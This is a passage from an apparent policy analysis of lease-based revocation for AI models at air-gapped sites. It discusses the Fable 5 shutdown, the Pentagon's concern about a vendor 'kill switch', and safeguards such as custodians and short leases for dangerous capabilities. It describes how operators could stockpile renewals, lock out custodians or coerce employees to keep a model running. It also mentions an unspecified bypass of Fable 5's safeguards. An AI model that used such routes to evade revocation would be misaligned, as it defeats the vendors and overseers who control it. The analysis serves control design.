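| Ship on six-month voyages that may last two months longer | 180 | 14 | 14 | 60 | 268 days | 178 days |

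A special courier shortens the longest delay by 76 days and travels only when something has gone wrong. For many sites on land, this is probably the cheapest improvement. It doesn't help a ship that can't receive disks at sea, so the vendor has to accept that such a ship may keep the model for almost nine months after its access is revoked.

### Several renewals in one delivery

If a site gets six 30-day renewals on one disk instead of a 180-day lease, the operator still has 180 days of access, because it can load the renewals one after another and the vendor can't take back the unused ones. In general, n renewals of t days that arrive together last as long as a single lease of n × t days. Adding start and end dates doesn't change this, even if a sealed clock enforces them, because the last renewal is still valid until day 180. Chip regulators face the same problem when owners save up usage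 licences.

Overlapping leases can accumulate into a batch without the vendor intending it. Suppose a site has no sealed clock, nothing may leave it, and the vendor sends a 180-day renewal every 90 days. Each term starts when the operator loads the renewal, so the operator can wait to load it until the previous lease has run out. By day 360 the operator has received five leases, worth 900 days, and used 360. If the vendor withdraws permission that day, the model can run for another 540 days, plus the grace period.

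The vendor can prevent this by granting 180 days at the start and only 90 with each later delivery. The operator then has 180 days left on day 360, as intended. If a disk is lost, the next courier brings a copy with the same serial number, so the program won't accept both the copy and the original. Renewals with a nonce don't accumulate.

### A hosted model can stop the same day

Anthropic's customers use Claude Fable 5 over the network. The model went into service on 9 June 2026, according to *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian news report from am.ee. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its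 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Gokkoyun (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, confirms that it did so the same day.

Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the Commerce Department had imposed the rule in a private letter. Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor software flaws that were already known. On 26 June the government eased some restrictions on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day.

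The shutdown covered Anthropic's own service and partner platforms such as AWS Bedrock, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). am.ee reports that open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error and that new ones started on the user's default model or the older Opus 4.8.

By contrast, a copy at an air-gapped site could have run until 8 January 2027, counting the grace period, if its operator had renewed a 180-day lease just before the directive and refused to cooperate. The dispute lasted 18 days, so it would hardly have affected the site. That is convenient if the alarm turns out to be exaggerated. But even if the flaw had been serious, Anthropic could not have stopped this copy in June, whatever the directive required.

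### Why operators object

Operators tend to be more likely to miss a renewal when they need the model more. A flood that fills a hospital's wards can also block the road to it. A crisis may keep a ship at sea longer, and a military unit that is hiding its position may be unable to receive a courier for months. An enemy who knows about the lease could also stop the models without attacking the sites, by intercepting the couriers or attacking the vendor's signing office.

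The vendor can also use a renewal as leverage in a dispute over price or permitted uses. A government that controls the vendor could use renewals the same way against a foreign customer. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the pause had affected customers in Britain as well as the US and raised the question of technological sovereignty. According to am.ee, he also pointed to the government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips.

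A third risk is a fault at the vendor. If its signing service breaks down when all earlier renewals have succeeded, the first sites in the 210-day case would stop about four months later, which should be long enough for a repair. With 14-day leases renewed weekly, the first sites would stop after a week. A bug in the expiry code is worse, because it could stop every site running that version on the same day, regardless of lease length.

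Replacing a model also takes time. On 5 March 2026, the Department of War gave its own units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that an official conceded the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* quoted a Georgetown University analyst who expected the removal to be "painful for all involved".

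In the 210-day case, an operator whose renewal fails to arrive on day 104 has 106 days left. For it to have 180 days left, the lease and grace period would have to total 284 days. The vendor could give notice earlier, but one worried about misuse wouldn't want to.

#### The Pentagon's fear of a remote off-switch

The best-documented argument about this power comes from the same dispute. In late 2025 and early 2026, the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, the department argued in its filing that the company might disable or alter its model "before or during ongoing warfighting operations" if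 it felt the military had crossed its limits.

Anthropic replied that it had no such power. AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who wrote that the company has no back door or remote "kill switch" and could deliver updates only with the approval of the government and the cloud provider. According to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*, the government conceded at a hearing in March that it had no evidence Anthropic could update the model without the department's consent, though it said an audit was under way. Anthropic repeated its position to an appeals court in April, according to WJXT's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026).

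On 27 August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had offered nothing to rebut the evidence that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. By then the department had shifted its argument to the risk that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged new version. In May, appeals judge Gregory Katsas had said that everyone knows the military will need a newer model within about three months, so it hardly matters whether the worry is about the current model or the next one (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

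An expiring key would have weakened Anthropic's defence, because a vendor that must sign each lease renewal can't claim that it has no means of shutting the model down. It can still say that it can't switch the model off on a day of its choosing, and that the operator knows the last possible day months ahead. A commander may find a known end date easier to plan around than a hidden switch, but it can still fall in the middle of an operation.

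Katsas's remark also weakens the operator's objection to leases. A customer who gets a permanent copy instead of a lease protects the model it already has, but the vendor still has influence because the customer depends on it for every later model.

#### Contracts that rule out revocation

Some customers might prohibit revocation in the contract. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, drafted a clause that would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence to use an AI system for the length of the contract, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). A vendor could presumably have met that condition with a lease that ends with the contract, but not with a 180-day lease that it might refuse to renew.

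After pushback from industry, GSA narrowed the licence to the purposes of each contract. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that contractors don't have to disclose their model weights under the June version.

Other customers would rather have an alternative ready than negotiate over the vendor's powers. After the Fable 5 shutdown, *Build for the Off Switch*, in the newsletter On Energy, advised companies to treat access to the newest models as a supply that could be cut off and to keep open-weight models in reserve. This is one newsletter's opinion, but the advice suits an air-gapped site well, since staff there can't download a substitute after the leased model stops.

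### Five compromises

The table applies each compromise to the 210-day case. Where someone on the site approves continued use, the figures assume weekly approvals and two days for the vendor's decision to reach that person. All five compromises also depend on the TEE and on a clock that the operator can't slow down.

| Arrangement | Longest delay if the operator resists | Whom the vendor must trust | Whom the operator must trust |
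|---|---|---|---|
| Key broker on the site, inside a TEE | 210 days | Nobody new | The vendor |
| Independent custodian approves use each week | 9 days, or 210 if the custodian sides with the operator | The custodian | The custodian and the vendor |
| Two-week lease for dangerous functions only | 14 days for those functions, 210 for the rest | Nobody new, if those functions have their own weights and key | The vendor's choice of functions |
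| No grace period; the operator's own open model takes over | 180 days | Nobody new | Its own backup model |
| Vendor's employee on the site approves use each week | 9 days, or 210 if the employee gives in | The employee | An outsider in a secure area |

#### A key broker on the site

A broker inside the site can hold the vendor's long lease and issue daily leases to the machines that run the model. A server restarted after a power cut then gets its key in seconds instead of waiting two weeks for a courier. The site also needs only one outside renewal for all its machines.

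Daily leases from a broker do little to speed up revocation, because an operator who blocks the broker's next renewal can keep it issuing them until its own lease ends. The vendor also has to stop the broker from issuing any lease that ends after the broker's own. Otherwise, a broker that issues 30-day leases on its last day extends the revocation delay from 210 days to 240.

A single broker can fail, but two brokers on separate power supplies could attest to each other and restore each other's keys. The vendor still has to make sure that the operator's staff can't change the brokers' rules.

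#### An independent custodian

A custodian could hold a second signing key, so that the model needs both the vendor's 180-day lease and a weekly approval that the custodian signs on site. People at an air-gapped site can usually still make phone calls, so if the vendor withdraws permission, it can tell the custodian to stop signing.

If the operator locks the custodian out, approvals end and the model stops within a week. Even an operator who wins the custodian over can run the model only until the vendor's lease ends. A batch of short renewals can also support revocation if the custodian holds the batch and releases the renewals one at a time.

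In court filings from March 2026, the US Defense Department said it was working with cloud providers so that Anthropic's leadership couldn't change the deployed systems on its own, AI News reports. A custodian of a leased model would have to restrain the operator as well as the vendor, so neither could have the power to fire it or give it orders. The Fable 5 directive shows how hard that is to arrange across borders. A foreign operator would worry that the US government could give an American custodian the same order it gave the vendor, and the vendor might not trust a custodian in the operator's country.

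Some operators will want more than a witness. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests that several regulators, or a fraction such as two thirds of them, could sign each chip licence, mainly so that nobody can forge one with a single stolen key. A model could require signatures from any two of the vendor, the custodian and the operator's own government. Since that government would presumably always sign, the vendor could no longer end a lease alone. This protects the operator against pressure and lets the model keep running if the vendor goes bankrupt. But if the vendor wants to stop the model and the custodian sees no good reason to, the model runs for as long as the custodian keeps signing.

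#### Short leases for dangerous functions

A vendor may worry less about an operator summarising documents for another seven months than about one that keeps finding weaknesses in other people's computers. The vendor could therefore lease the ordinary model for 180 days and require a 14-day lease for advanced hacking or biology capabilities.

The vendor has to choose how to separate the functions. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but its safeguards block certain queries and pass them to Opus 4.8. A leased model could do the same until it receives a valid short lease. But the filter would then be the only barrier between the operator and the dangerous function, and a way around such safeguards led to the June directive.

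Putting the dangerous functions in separate weights, such as an add-on with its own key, would be safer because the program can erase those weights when the short lease ends. This works only if the main model can't do much without the add-on.

The minimum-lease formula also applies to the short lease. If the courier comes every 90 days and the turnaround is 14 days, a 14-day lease expires just as the renewal arrives. The site would need a faster route, such as an officer who reads the nonce over the telephone and types in the signed reply. Without one, most of the time the site can't use the functions covered by the short lease, and a military customer may need them most urgently when the telephone isn't working.

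#### Reduced service after expiry

The site can switch to a weaker model that the operator already owns instead of running the leased model slowly during a grace period. Something similar happened to Fable 5 customers in June, when new sessions moved to another Claude model. An air-gapped site can use an open-weight model, which needs no lease.

The vendor can then set the grace period to zero. This cuts the longest revocation delay from 210 days to 180 and the average from 165 to 135. If a delivery fails, the leased model stops on day 180, its weights are erased, and the site uses the backup until the replacement arrives on day 194.

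The operator has to keep the backup installed and practise with it. Galpin-Swan (2026) writes in *Disconnected AI, more than just GPUs and open models* that a locally hosted open model usually takes much more engineering to match the results of a cloud service. The article was written for DXC Technology, which sells such installations. A hospital that first tries its backup on the day the lease ends may find that none of the hospital's forms work with it.

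#### A person on the site

The vendor could also post an employee at the site to sign weekly approvals with a hardware key and leave if the vendor withdraws permission. Unlike the protected program, the employee can check the seals on the clock and report missing machines. Alternatively, an employee could visit every 90 days and renew the lease on the spot, which saves most of the turnaround time but still delays revocation by months.

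OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only service for classified work, not a deployment at a disconnected site. OpenAI runs the safety systems itself, and its security-cleared engineers help the government. It doesn't put its models on "edge devices", meaning equipment in the field, and it can terminate the contract if the government breaks the terms. This arrangement keeps control with OpenAI, but a ship or field unit that loses its connection also loses the model.

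The vendor's employee works in a building that the operator controls. Guards can keep the employee from leaving, and the operator may be able to get another signature by threatening them. The vendor can limit the damage by letting the employee sign only weekly approvals, which cannot extend the 180-day lease. The operator also has to give an outsider clearance and a desk near secret material, and a submarine may not have a spare bunk.
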